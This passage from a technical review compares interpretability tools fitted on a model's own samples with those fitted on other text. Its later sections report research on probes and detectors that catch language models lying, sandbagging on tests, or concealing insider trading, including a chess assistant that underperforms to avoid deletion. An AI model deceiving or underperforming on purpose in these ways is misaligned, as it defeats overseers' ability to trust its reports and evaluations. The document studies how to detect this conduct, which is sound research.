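| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 54 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 87.5 | 90 |

Dictionaries trained on the model's own samples had the fewest such features in five of the seven models, but the counts are tiny, and even the highest, 110.5, is 0.6% of Gemma's dictionary. The relative difference is substantial for the two larger Llama models and negligible for GPT-2 when its own samples are compared with the Pile.

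These features are also probably not fake. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on a large share of tokens and found that many have a real function. Some track a token's position, and others regulate how uncertain the model's next prediction is. A position feature should be active on random tokens, because they have positions too. When Sun and Stolfo removed these features' directions from the activations and trained new SAEs, few features of this kind appeared, which suggests that they come from the model's activations and are not an artifact of SAE training.

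The count also depends on the training method. McDougall and colleagues penalized features that are active too often and eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary text. An SAE trained that way would probably score close to zero on Cho and colleagues' test, whatever text it was fitted on.

The test misses the kind of feature expected under the argument about unfamiliar text. For example, if an SAE fitted on FLAN learned a feature for the wording of one FLAN template, the feature would pass as genuine because random tokens would almost never contain that wording.

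### Preserving the model's predictions

Another test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. For test text from D, the cross-entropy difference is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log Q_{\text{SAE}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log Q(x)\right]$$

where $Q_{\text{SAE}}$ is the model running on reconstructed activations. A perfect reconstruction gives zero. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than the previous two scores, because it depends on what the model does with the activations.

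Cho and colleagues tested the SAEs on five kinds of text: the three they had used for fitting, another web corpus, and children's stories. For Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE fitted on FineWeb damaged the model's predictions considerably more than the one fitted on the model's own samples, which also performed more consistently across the five kinds of text. But the SAE fitted on the Pile did about as well as the one fitted on samples, which suggests more that FineWeb was a poor choice for this model than that its own samples were a good one. These measurements come from only one of the two seeds.

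A low cross-entropy difference can coexist with missing features, because rare ones hardly affect the average. The features that are present may not be useful individually either. A simplified SAE without the sparsity rule shows why. Suppose the columns of $W$ are feature directions at right angles to one another, so that the reconstruction is $\hat h = WW^\top h$. Rotating the features among themselves by a matrix $R$ changes every one of them, but

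$$(WR)(WR)^\top = W R R^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so the reconstruction is identical. A concept that one feature represented before the rotation may be spread over dozens afterwards.

This argument comes from Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. A real SAE has less freedom, because a rotation would usually make more features active at once, so they also tested the idea experimentally. They trained Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each on text from the previous round's model, and continued training control models on real text. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times.

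Gupte and colleagues then fine-tuned the original models' SAEs on the changed models, which largely restored reconstruction. For Pythia, a probe using all the SAE's features also recovered, but a probe limited to one, two or five features still did worse than in the control. The results for Gemma varied by layer. Self-sampling involves no such retraining, so the experiment is not evidence that self-sampling spreads concepts across more features. But it does show that Cho and colleagues' reconstruction scores can't rule this out.

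### Probing reconstructed activations

Cho and colleagues fitted probes on SAE-reconstructed activations for three classification tasks, using six of the models. A probe's accuracy should fall if the reconstruction discards information the probe uses. SAEs trained on the model's own samples won 12 of the 18 comparisons, which is, on the face of it, the strongest result for own samples. With three kinds of text, chance alone would give each about six wins.

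The wins look less impressive alongside the average accuracies for the six models:

| Task | Own samples | FineWeb | Pile | Wins for own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.0% | 3 of 6 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 72.0% | 70.2% | 71.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Yelp (sentiment of business reviews) | 89.6% | 89.7% | 89.3% | 3 of 6 |
| All three | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 12 of 18 |

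On average, the models' own samples beat FineWeb by 0.1 percentage points and the Pile by 0.2. Some of the wins were very narrow, such as Llama 3.2 3B's 0.01-point win over the Pile on CoLA, and some of the losses were large, such as Gemma's 6.7-point loss to FineWeb on SST-2.

Half of the wins came from CoLA, where the models' own samples did better for every model. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so a probe that always answered "grammatical" would score about 70%. Most of the probes barely beat that, and several did worse. Differences of a point or two in this range may reflect how often a probe answers "grammatical" more than what it has learned about grammar.

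Like the cross-entropy difference, this test could miss a complete reshuffling of the individual features, because the probes take the whole reconstruction as input. It also covers only common properties of ordinary English, so a researcher who wants to detect a rare behaviour would learn little from accuracy on restaurant reviews.

### Pythia and its real training text

Only the Pythia results compare a model's samples with something close to the text they are meant to replace. For the other models, the Pile and FineWeb are themselves substitutes for P. Even for Pythia the match isn't exact, because Cho and colleagues used a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts.

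SAEs trained on Pythia 1.4B's own samples had as many features active on random tokens as SAEs trained on the Pile. For Pythia 2.8B, the SAEs trained on samples had three more, out of 15,360 features. Cho and colleagues say the Pythia models are exceptions because they were trained on the Pile, which overlaps with both web corpora. That would fit their theory that samples have no advantage when the real training text is available. But the Pile SAEs should then have had the fewest such features, and the FineWeb SAEs had slightly fewer for both models. The differences are too small to support any explanation.

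The probes gave mixed results. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own samples did better than the Pile on all three tasks, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For Pythia 2.8B, they did better on CoLA by 2.0 points but worse on Yelp by 0.5 and on SST-2 by 3.2. If the samples were only an imperfect copy of P, they should rarely do better than the Pile, so the gains probably reflect noise or some advantage of simpler text.

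Cho and colleagues give no shared feature ratio for Pythia SAEs fitted on the Pile, so their stability results don't compare a model's own samples with its real training text for any of the seven models. They also don't match the features of the Pile SAEs with those of the SAEs fitted on samples. With the overlap between two Pile SAEs with different seeds as a baseline, that comparison would show directly whether self-sampling recovers the dictionary a researcher would have got from P. It would be easy to run, since the samples and code are public and each SAE needed only one consumer graphics card.

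The Pythia results are consistent with self-sampling being a reasonable substitute for P when a researcher needs good average reconstruction, but they provide almost no evidence about rare features.

### Chat models and Gemma Scope 2

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any instruction-tuned or reasoning models or check whether individual features were interpretable. The first omission matters because most of the closed-data models people use are post-trained, and post-trained models are more certain of the next token when reading their own text. G. and Lindsey traced this effect through the training stages of OLMo 3 32B and found it essentially absent in the base model. Fine-tuning on example conversations introduced it, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning then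 strengthened it.

For a base model, then, whether the model wrote the text itself may make little difference to the activations. An SAE fitted on a post-trained model's replies might be suitable for monitoring what an assistant writes, but not for studying how it processes a user's documents.

Google DeepMind (2025) used on-policy text for the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. This set of SAEs and related tools, released on 19 December, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues fitted SAEs for the base models on pretraining text, then fine-tuned copies on the chat models' own replies to prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model SAE has a chat counterpart.

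Starting from an existing SAE made training faster and kept the number of active features steady. It also lets researchers compare a feature before and after post-training, because the two dictionaries begin with the same features in the same order. The method relies on the finding that most features of a base model remain useful in the chat version.

Google trained the chat SAEs on replies because the SAEs are for studying chat models' replies. It had the pretraining text, so it wasn't using replies to make up for missing data. Studying replies is a good reason to use on-policy text, but it concerns D and doesn't support the idea that samples reproduce P.

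Gemma Scope 2 is evidence of what an experienced team chose to do. McDougall and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect of the choice, and they ran their evaluations on pretraining text unless they note otherwise. To learn whether Gemma's replies helped, they could have fine-tuned copies of the same SAE on equal amounts of three kinds of text:

- Gemma's replies to the LMSYS prompts
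- the replies that other chatbots originally gave to those prompts
- more pretraining text

Testing all the copies on the same conversations would separate the benefit of chat data from the benefit of Gemma having written it.

The fine-tuning may change little at most depths. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares SAEs fitted on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream 7B, a diffusion language model. When the experimenters inserted each SAE into the instruction-tuned model as it answered instructions, the two disturbed its predictions about equally at five of the six layers tested and differed only at the deepest. The experiment compares models rather than texts, and a diffusion model may behave differently from Gemma, but the result suggests that researchers should look for an effect of on-policy text in the last layers first.

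Other developers of large SAE collections have mostly trained them on existing text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data for five of these collections. Llama Scope used a public web corpus, while Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope used their companies' private data. The paper's own SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, because other researchers can obtain it. Samples from a model with undisclosed training data would be just as easy to share, so reproducibility alone isn't a reason to prefer web text.

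No one appears to have repeated the FaithfulSAE comparison on newer models. The closest controlled experiment from 2026 concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one part of its training, the oracle learns to predict the tokens before or after the activations it receives. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced FineWeb with the studied model's own chains of thought in that part. They kept everything else fixed, including the 50 million training tokens, and used three seeds.

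The oracle's score on Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.274. Replacing the question-and-answer data instead of the web pages raised it to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues describe the gain from on-policy text as modest. They had expected more because such text should reveal more of what the model is representing. The first replacement also changed the type of text, from web pages to reasoning, so another model's chains of thought might have helped just as much, particularly as people often use these oracles to study reasoning.

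### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and little web text resembles them. Researchers who want features for backtracking or checking an answer therefore usually fit SAEs on reasoning traces, which often come from the model being studied. This is the most common form of self-sampling for SAEs, although the prompts come from existing problem sets.

The largest model among these examples is DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for it, a general one fitted on a custom set of reasoning problems and another fitted on OpenR1-Math, a mathematics dataset. The general SAE has features for behaviours such as backtracking.

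Goodfire also found that different features were active in the prompt, the chain of thought and the final answer. However, R1 often opens its reasoning with a phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", and its activations during that phrase resembled those in the prompt. Steering the model with a feature worked only after this phrase. Researchers who collect traces therefore need to decide which parts to include, because an SAE fitted only on the middle of the reasoning could describe the answers badly.

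In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted separate SAEs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for two modes, one in which it reasoned before answering and one in which they forced it to answer directly. They gave the model mathematics problems and collected 108 million tokens in the reasoning mode and 65 million in the direct mode. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which 20 were active on each token by the end of training. The 20 most active features in each SAE had lower average activity in the reasoning mode (about 9.0, compared with 11.7) but higher peaks (about 75, compared with 60).

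Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies on a few intensely active features, while direct answers use a broader set. Their design can't show whether this difference comes from the model or from the SAEs, which were trained on different kinds and amounts of text, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. Training a single SAE on an equal mixture of both kinds of text would allow a fairer comparison, because the same features would describe both modes.

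Their test of individual features is stronger evidence that the SAE found something the model uses. Suppressing one of the three most active features while the model was reasoning made its reasoning longer and more repetitive, and suppressing any of the three damaged the formatting of its mathematics. But a feature that affects formatting may have little to do with reasoning.

Another design averages activations over whole sentences. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses 430,122 sentences that four distilled reasoning models wrote when answering 12,102 exam questions. Its SAEs allow only three features to be active per sentence, which pushes them to sort sentences into types of reasoning step, but averaging discards most of what a token-level SAE would describe. The sample is also far smaller than the 100 million tokens used in the FaithfulSAE experiments,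 so how much text is enough depends heavily on how detailed a dictionary the researcher wants.

Some studies use traces from a different model. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) examines smaller models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. It fits crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, on R1's traces and general text. The features specific to the distilled models included one for doubting a previous step, often marked by the word "wait", and one for verifying an answer.

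The smaller models didn't generate R1's traces, but they were fine-tuned on similar data. To test self-sampling on post-trained models, a researcher could fit one SAE on R1's traces, as a stand-in for the last stage of P, and another on the distilled model's own answers to the same problems. Matching the two dictionaries would show whether the model's answers can replace its fine-tuning data. None of these studies makes that comparison or compares traces with web text.

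The features also need checking, because reasoning traces are full of stock phrases, and a feature that seems to represent reconsidering an answer may only detect the word "wait". Ma and Liang (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when they inserted just a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

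Ma and Liang then had a language model look for counterexamples to the remaining candidates. It produced text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate them. They also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. When a simple cue always accompanies reasoning, a sparsity rule favours that cue over the many varied patterns that make up the reasoning itself. The more a model repeats certain phrases, the stronger those cues will be in its own traces. Inserting the phrases into other text and paraphrasing the traces would expose many features that respond to the cues rather than the reasoning, and neither test requires the model's training data.

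## Lenses and probes fitted on model-generated text

An SAE learns its features from the calibration data, so it can lack features for subjects missing from that data. With lenses and probes, the type of output is chosen before fitting. A lens predicts tokens, and a probe predicts the answer to one question, such as whether the assistant is lying. The most common kind of fitted lens uses the model's own outputs as labels. A probe needs labels from another source, and those labels cause most of its problems.

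### The tuned lens

Missing training data doesn't affect the logit lens, which needs no fitting. The tuned lens fits its matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell(x))\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a context from the calibration data and $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's own prediction of the next token. The token that actually came next doesn't appear in the loss. An invented fact in a sample is therefore harmless as far as the labels go, because the model's prediction after it is still the model's real prediction. Sampling at a lower temperature would change the contexts but not the labels.

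The choice of contexts still matters because the lens, like the straight line fitted to a curve, has to favour some contexts over others.

Belrose and colleagues fitted their Pythia lenses on text from the Pile's validation split (Tuned Lens, *Training and evaluating lenses*). They also fitted a lens for LLaMA 13B and one for Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA, and compared the two lenses on Vicuna. On RedPajama text, the LLaMA lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's. On conversations with an assistant, there was no significant difference between them.

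Fine-tuning evidently changed little of what the lens relies on. But both lenses were fitted on RedPajama, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lens fitted on conversations would have done better on conversations.

The result suggests a way to avoid sampling from post-trained models. If the base model is also available, a researcher could fit a lens on the base model's samples, where the cross-entropy argument applies, and then use it on the post-trained version. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three post-trained versions without refitting, although that lens was fitted on generic text rather than samples from the model.

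Belrose and colleagues also moved lenses between layers of the largest Pythia model. The penalty tended to be smaller between layers whose activations had more similar covariances, meaning that the entries of the vectors varied together in more similar ways (rank correlation −0.78). They didn't test whether the same relation holds between texts. If it does, a researcher could predict whether a lens would transfer between the model's samples and D by comparing the covariances of the activations on each.

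A tuned lens may be most sensitive to the text it is fitted on in the early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector $b_\ell$. This vector is the same for every input, so it probably just raises the scores of tokens that are common in the calibration data. Since models' samples tend to overuse common tokens, a lens fitted on samples might raise those scores too much.

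### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which needs no labels. It measures how a small change to a middle-layer activation would change the model's final-layer activations, averaged over many contexts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the original activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, at that position or a later one.

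The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens can produce different readings of the same computation. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "Mars" and then, in later layers, "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions for intermediate concepts like "Mars" changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's directions. Yet the tuned lens matched the model's final prediction best at every depth, which is what its loss trains it to do. So even a very low loss on perfectly representative text wouldn't show that a tuned lens reveals the model's intermediate steps.

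The Jacobian lens can be fitted on little text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data, about one five-hundredth of the tokens used for a tuned lens. When fitted on only 10 sequences, it still found intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out some token positions did not meaningfully improve the lens.

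These tests scored the lens on prompts with known intermediate concepts. Two lenses could get the same score and still show different words for most activations. The average itself certainly depends on the text. If $J_\ell(x)$ is the Jacobian in context $x$, the lenses for samples and for training text differ by

$$J_\ell^Q - J_\ell^P = \sum_x \left[Q(x) - P(x)\right] J_\ell(x)$$

The difference arises because the remaining layers are nonlinear, so $J_\ell(x)$ can vary with context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens as a linear approximation to the nonlinear relation between an activation and the average of the final-layer activations that follow it.

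### English and Chinese lenses for the same model

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, measured how much the choice of fitting text changes a lens's predictions. They fitted Jacobian lenses for Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B on C4 web text in different languages, then applied the lenses to the same activations from 80 prompts. For Ministral, they also fitted two lenses on separate sets of texts in the same language, a baseline that most SAE comparisons lack. They tried a simpler fitted lens too, a ridge regression related to the tuned lens.

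| Model | Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens, across four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Two English | 1–8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Two Chinese | 2–10% |
| Ministral 3 8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | English and German | 29–80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | English and Chinese, ridge regression | 24–94% |

Each lens in the table was fitted on 100 texts. The Qwen Jacobian lenses disagreed about as much when fitted on 300, as expected if the disagreement comes from the distribution of the texts rather than the amount of data.

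Many of the disagreements between the English and Chinese lenses were about wording. Given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens predicted "London" and the Chinese lens predicted the Chinese word for London. He et al. broke each token's score into contributions from features shared across the vocabulary. When the lenses disagreed, the largest contribution to their top tokens came from the same feature in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. The remaining disagreements may involve more than translation.

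The language of the tokens a lens shows depends partly on its calibration data. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, most of the top tokens were in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This undermines the inference some researchers have made that models "think in English" because a lens shows English words in the middle of a Chinese prompt.

A lens fitted on a model's samples would likewise depend on the languages the model writes in. Starting every sample with an English word, as Williams and colleagues did for some models, would push the lens towards English. A model's English samples surely differ much less from English web text than English differs from Chinese, so self-sampling would probably have a far smaller effect than the one He and colleagues reported.

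### Lenses and self-sampled text

No published experiment appears to compare a lens fitted on a model's own samples with one fitted on its real training text. Recent studies mostly use whatever general text is convenient. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) follows the original recipe with 1,000 passages from WikiText. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits a Jacobian lens for Qwen3 8B on 24 generic chains of thought, each cut to 128 tokens. That is at most 3,072 tokens, so a few unusual passages could noticeably affect the average.

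Fitting a lens on narrow text may be worse than not fitting one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fitted a restricted tuned lens, which could rescale and shift the entries of an activation but not mix them, on about 8,000 activations per layer from the prompts for 12 tasks. On four of the six models, this lens made the answers slightly harder to read than the logit lens did, which needs no fitting. The restriction could explain this result as well as the narrow text could.

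The design in He et al. would work for self-sampling with almost no changes. On a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, a researcher could fit two lenses on separate batches of training text and two on separate batches of samples, then apply all four to the same activations. If lenses from different sources disagreed no more often than lenses from the same source, the samples would be an adequate substitute for training text in that use. He et al. needed about 11 hours on one graphics card to fit a Jacobian lens on 100 texts for Qwen3.5 9B, so fitting four such lenses would take about two days.

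Short sequences suit self-sampling because a 128-token sample usually ends before the model has drifted far or fallen into a loop. But every activation would come from the opening of a document, so the lens might be less accurate late in a long conversation.

Researchers should compare tuned lenses by their predictions, not their matrices. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, fitted lenses for GPT-2 Small whose matrices could differ from the identity along only 64 dimensions. On the last layer, the restricted lens's KL divergence was within 7% of an unrestricted lens's. Cutting the unrestricted lens down to 64 dimensions after fitting raised its divergence by 54%, so the restricted lens was a different solution that worked about as well.

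Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that the maps have to agree only on activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect its output. This favors self-sampling if the samples produce the same range of activations as D. Outside that range, two lenses that look equally good on the samples may give quite different predictions.

### Means and covariances

One of Gurnee and colleagues' lenses does use model-written text. The Jacobian lens has a direction only for single tokens, so it can show "black" but not "blackmail". For their "template lens", they had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, with the word as the natural continuation but absent from the passage itself. They ran the studied model on the passages and computed a direction for each word $w$:

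$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of the passages for $w$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

The template lens performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts, and it held up on longer words, where the Jacobian lens did much worse. But it sometimes skipped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top of its lists. The results show that model-written text can produce a useful lens, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't fit the template lens on human-written passages for comparison. The model-written passages were also written on request, so they are quite unlike samples from the BOS token alone.

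The covariance needs more care than the mean because the formula inverts it. Suppose the activations vary along some direction with variance 1 on real text but only 0.25 on the samples, because the samples rarely cover the subject that the direction represents. Ignoring $\lambda$, the inverse multiplies that direction by 4 instead of the 1 that real text would give. Underrepresented subjects can therefore receive too much weight. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this effect but also weakens the correction in other directions.

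Several other methods depend on averages over text:

- **Mean ablation** removes information along a direction by setting the activation's component there to its average. Belrose and colleagues used this with text from the Pile to test which directions mattered to their lens. If the average came from unrepresentative samples, the replacement value could itself be unusual for the model and exaggerate the effect.
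- **Mean-centred steering** subtracts the average activation on background text from the average on text with the desired property, then adds the result to the model's activations. If 40% of the background samples are code, the steering vector will also push the model away from code.
- **Concept erasure** uses the covariance to remove a concept from activations with as little other change as possible. What counts as little depends on the text.
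- **ROME**, a method for changing one fact in a model's weights, uses a covariance estimated on Wikipedia to limit the effect on other inputs. Inputs unlike anything on Wikipedia get less protection.

Compression methods also rely on such second moments. A difference between the averages of two labelled sets, such as the refusal direction, is simpler because it needs no background text. Its quality depends on whether the two sets differ only in the intended property, and ensuring this is also the main difficulty with probes.

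### When a probe learns the wrong difference

Sampling from a model produces activations but no labels for most properties a probe might detect. A researcher has to elicit the behaviour and then decide which responses show it. One way is to instruct the model to lie in half the examples. This makes labelling easy, but the two classes then differ in their instructions as well as in honesty.

Suppose activations have two independent directions, one for lying and one for having been told to lie, each with variance 1. In the calibration data, the classes differ by 1 along the first and by 3 along the second. The best linear probe weights the directions 1 to 3. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the activations are normally distributed, this probe's AUROC on the calibration data is

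$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1^2 + 3^2}{2}}\right) \approx 0.99$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. When the model lies without being told to, the second direction carries no information and adds only noise. The AUROC falls to about 0.59. A probe that used only the first direction would have scored 0.76 in both settings, but anyone choosing by the score on the calibration data would have rejected it.

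The researcher needs examples in which the model lies without being told to, or is told to lie but doesn't. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would an exact match between the samples and the training data.

### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

The best-known test of this kind is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on cases where the model deceived without being told to, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging). The probes generalised to these more realistic cases, which is encouraging for the use of scripted examples in training probes.

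*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports less reliable transfer using Apollo's datasets with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, but only 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging.

To find the cause, they trained probes on the three target datasets using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations (the 100 directions along which those activations vary most). These probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The role-playing text had therefore exposed directions that could detect the other kinds of deception, but the original probe had put its weight on the wrong ones.

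Yoo and Skapars tried two ways of choosing better components while still fitting the weights on the role-playing data. The first was a greedy search that added whichever component most improved the score on labelled target examples. This shows roughly how well choosing components can work, but it can't be used for unknown kinds of deception because it needs labelled examples. The second used no target data. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component and rated how general the contrast seemed.

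| Probe trained on role-playing | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one source dataset, and didn't check whether the chosen directions affect the model's behaviour. Still, their results suggest that choosing which differences a probe is allowed to use can help more than finding calibration data that resembles P.

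In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) varied the reason for lying but had the same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write all the responses. In one set, the model was instructed to be honest or to deceive. In the other, the scenario gave it only an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether it had.

Probes trained on spontaneous lies classified 98.0% of instructed examples correctly, averaged over the two classes. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 89.3% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The gap was much wider when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, evidently because it labelled most of the lies as honest.

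All these responses were on-policy, so fitting a probe on the model's own words isn't enough if the circumstances differ. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe has to learn something more general to detect them. The spontaneous labels were also noisier, which may have made the probe less likely to fit quirks of one setting.

For steering, however, directions from instructed lies generally worked better for inducing or suppressing deception, even on spontaneous prompts. The best directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception. The best calibration data for detecting a behaviour may therefore not be the best for controlling it.

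### Responses written by someone else

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to flag possible lies in a model's training data so that a more reliable reviewer can check them. The original dataset paired truthful and deceptive responses written by people or leading commercial models. For the on-policy version, the researchers prompted the studied model to write both kinds of response and had a language model verify them. About 90% of the prompts yielded a usable pair.

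They tested every combination on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Probe trained on responses by | Probe used on responses by | Truthful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Fewest at both sizes |
| Others | The studied model | Most; over half for the 8B model at high detection rates |
| The studied model | Others | Approaching the worst case for the 70B model |
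| The studied model | The studied model | About as few as the best case for the 70B model, up to 90% detection |

False alarms on this scale would make a monitor useless if lies were rare. Suppose 1% of responses are lies, and the probe catches 99% of them but also flags half of the truthful responses. Only about one in fifty flagged responses would be a lie.

The probe trained and used on other authors' responses had the highest AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that these responses gave a cleaner signal because they were shorter and followed instructions better. On-policy text therefore has no general advantage, but it is useful for matching D when the probe will monitor what the model writes. Part of the reason may be that post-trained models process their own replies differently, as G. and Lindsey found, although differences in length and style could have the same effect.

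The same risk applies within a single calibration set. If the model writes the lies and people write the honest answers, a probe can score well by distinguishing model-written from human-written text, so both classes should come from the same source.

Real examples of a behaviour may be too scarce to train a probe on them alone. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from very few positive examples. Adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Generated text has regularities of its own, which a probe may learn to detect instead of the behaviour.

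### Lies from twelve settings

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, is the largest test of on-policy lies. Earlier detectors had failed to generalise, and one hypothesis was that they had learned the wrong features from lies the model hadn't written. Hopkins and colleagues therefore collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models, using 12 settings that put the models under some pressure to lie.

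To distinguish lies from mistakes, they first asked the model a question neutrally and recorded its answer, then asked again under pressure. In one setting, a chess assistant faced deletion if it played too well. In another, a star marked the correct answers in earlier multiple-choice examples, then marked a wrong option in the test question. The model often chose the starred option and justified it without mentioning the star. GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with access to the correct answers and changed about a quarter of the labels.

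Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors, rather than linear probes. They trained each model to answer whether it had lied in a given transcript, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

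Detectors transferred better between settings that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also worked on chess sandbagging, where the model again played down its abilities. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Each setting apparently had its own equivalent of the instruction to lie in the two-direction example, and using text the model had written itself did not remove it.

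The labels may be part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company spokesperson may not represent its statements as lies, and that a model that follows the star may have no access to the reason for its choice. If they are right, some of the examples labeled as lies have little in common inside the model, and no choice of text would produce a single detector for all of them.

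The study shows that on-policy text isn't enough for good transfer. It doesn't show whether such text helps, because it had no matched set of detectors trained only on lies written by others. It also leaves open how linear probes would do on the same data. A probe might transfer better because it has far less capacity than a fine-tuned model to fit the quirks of each setting, although Yoo and Skapars' results show that probes can fail in a similar way.

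A researcher may not need to fit anything to detect lies that are evident from the transcript. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply prompted to judge whether a response was a lie. Smaller models did much worse, and models of all sizes judged better when the prompt described the transcript as another AI's.

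## Self-generated text in quantization and pruning

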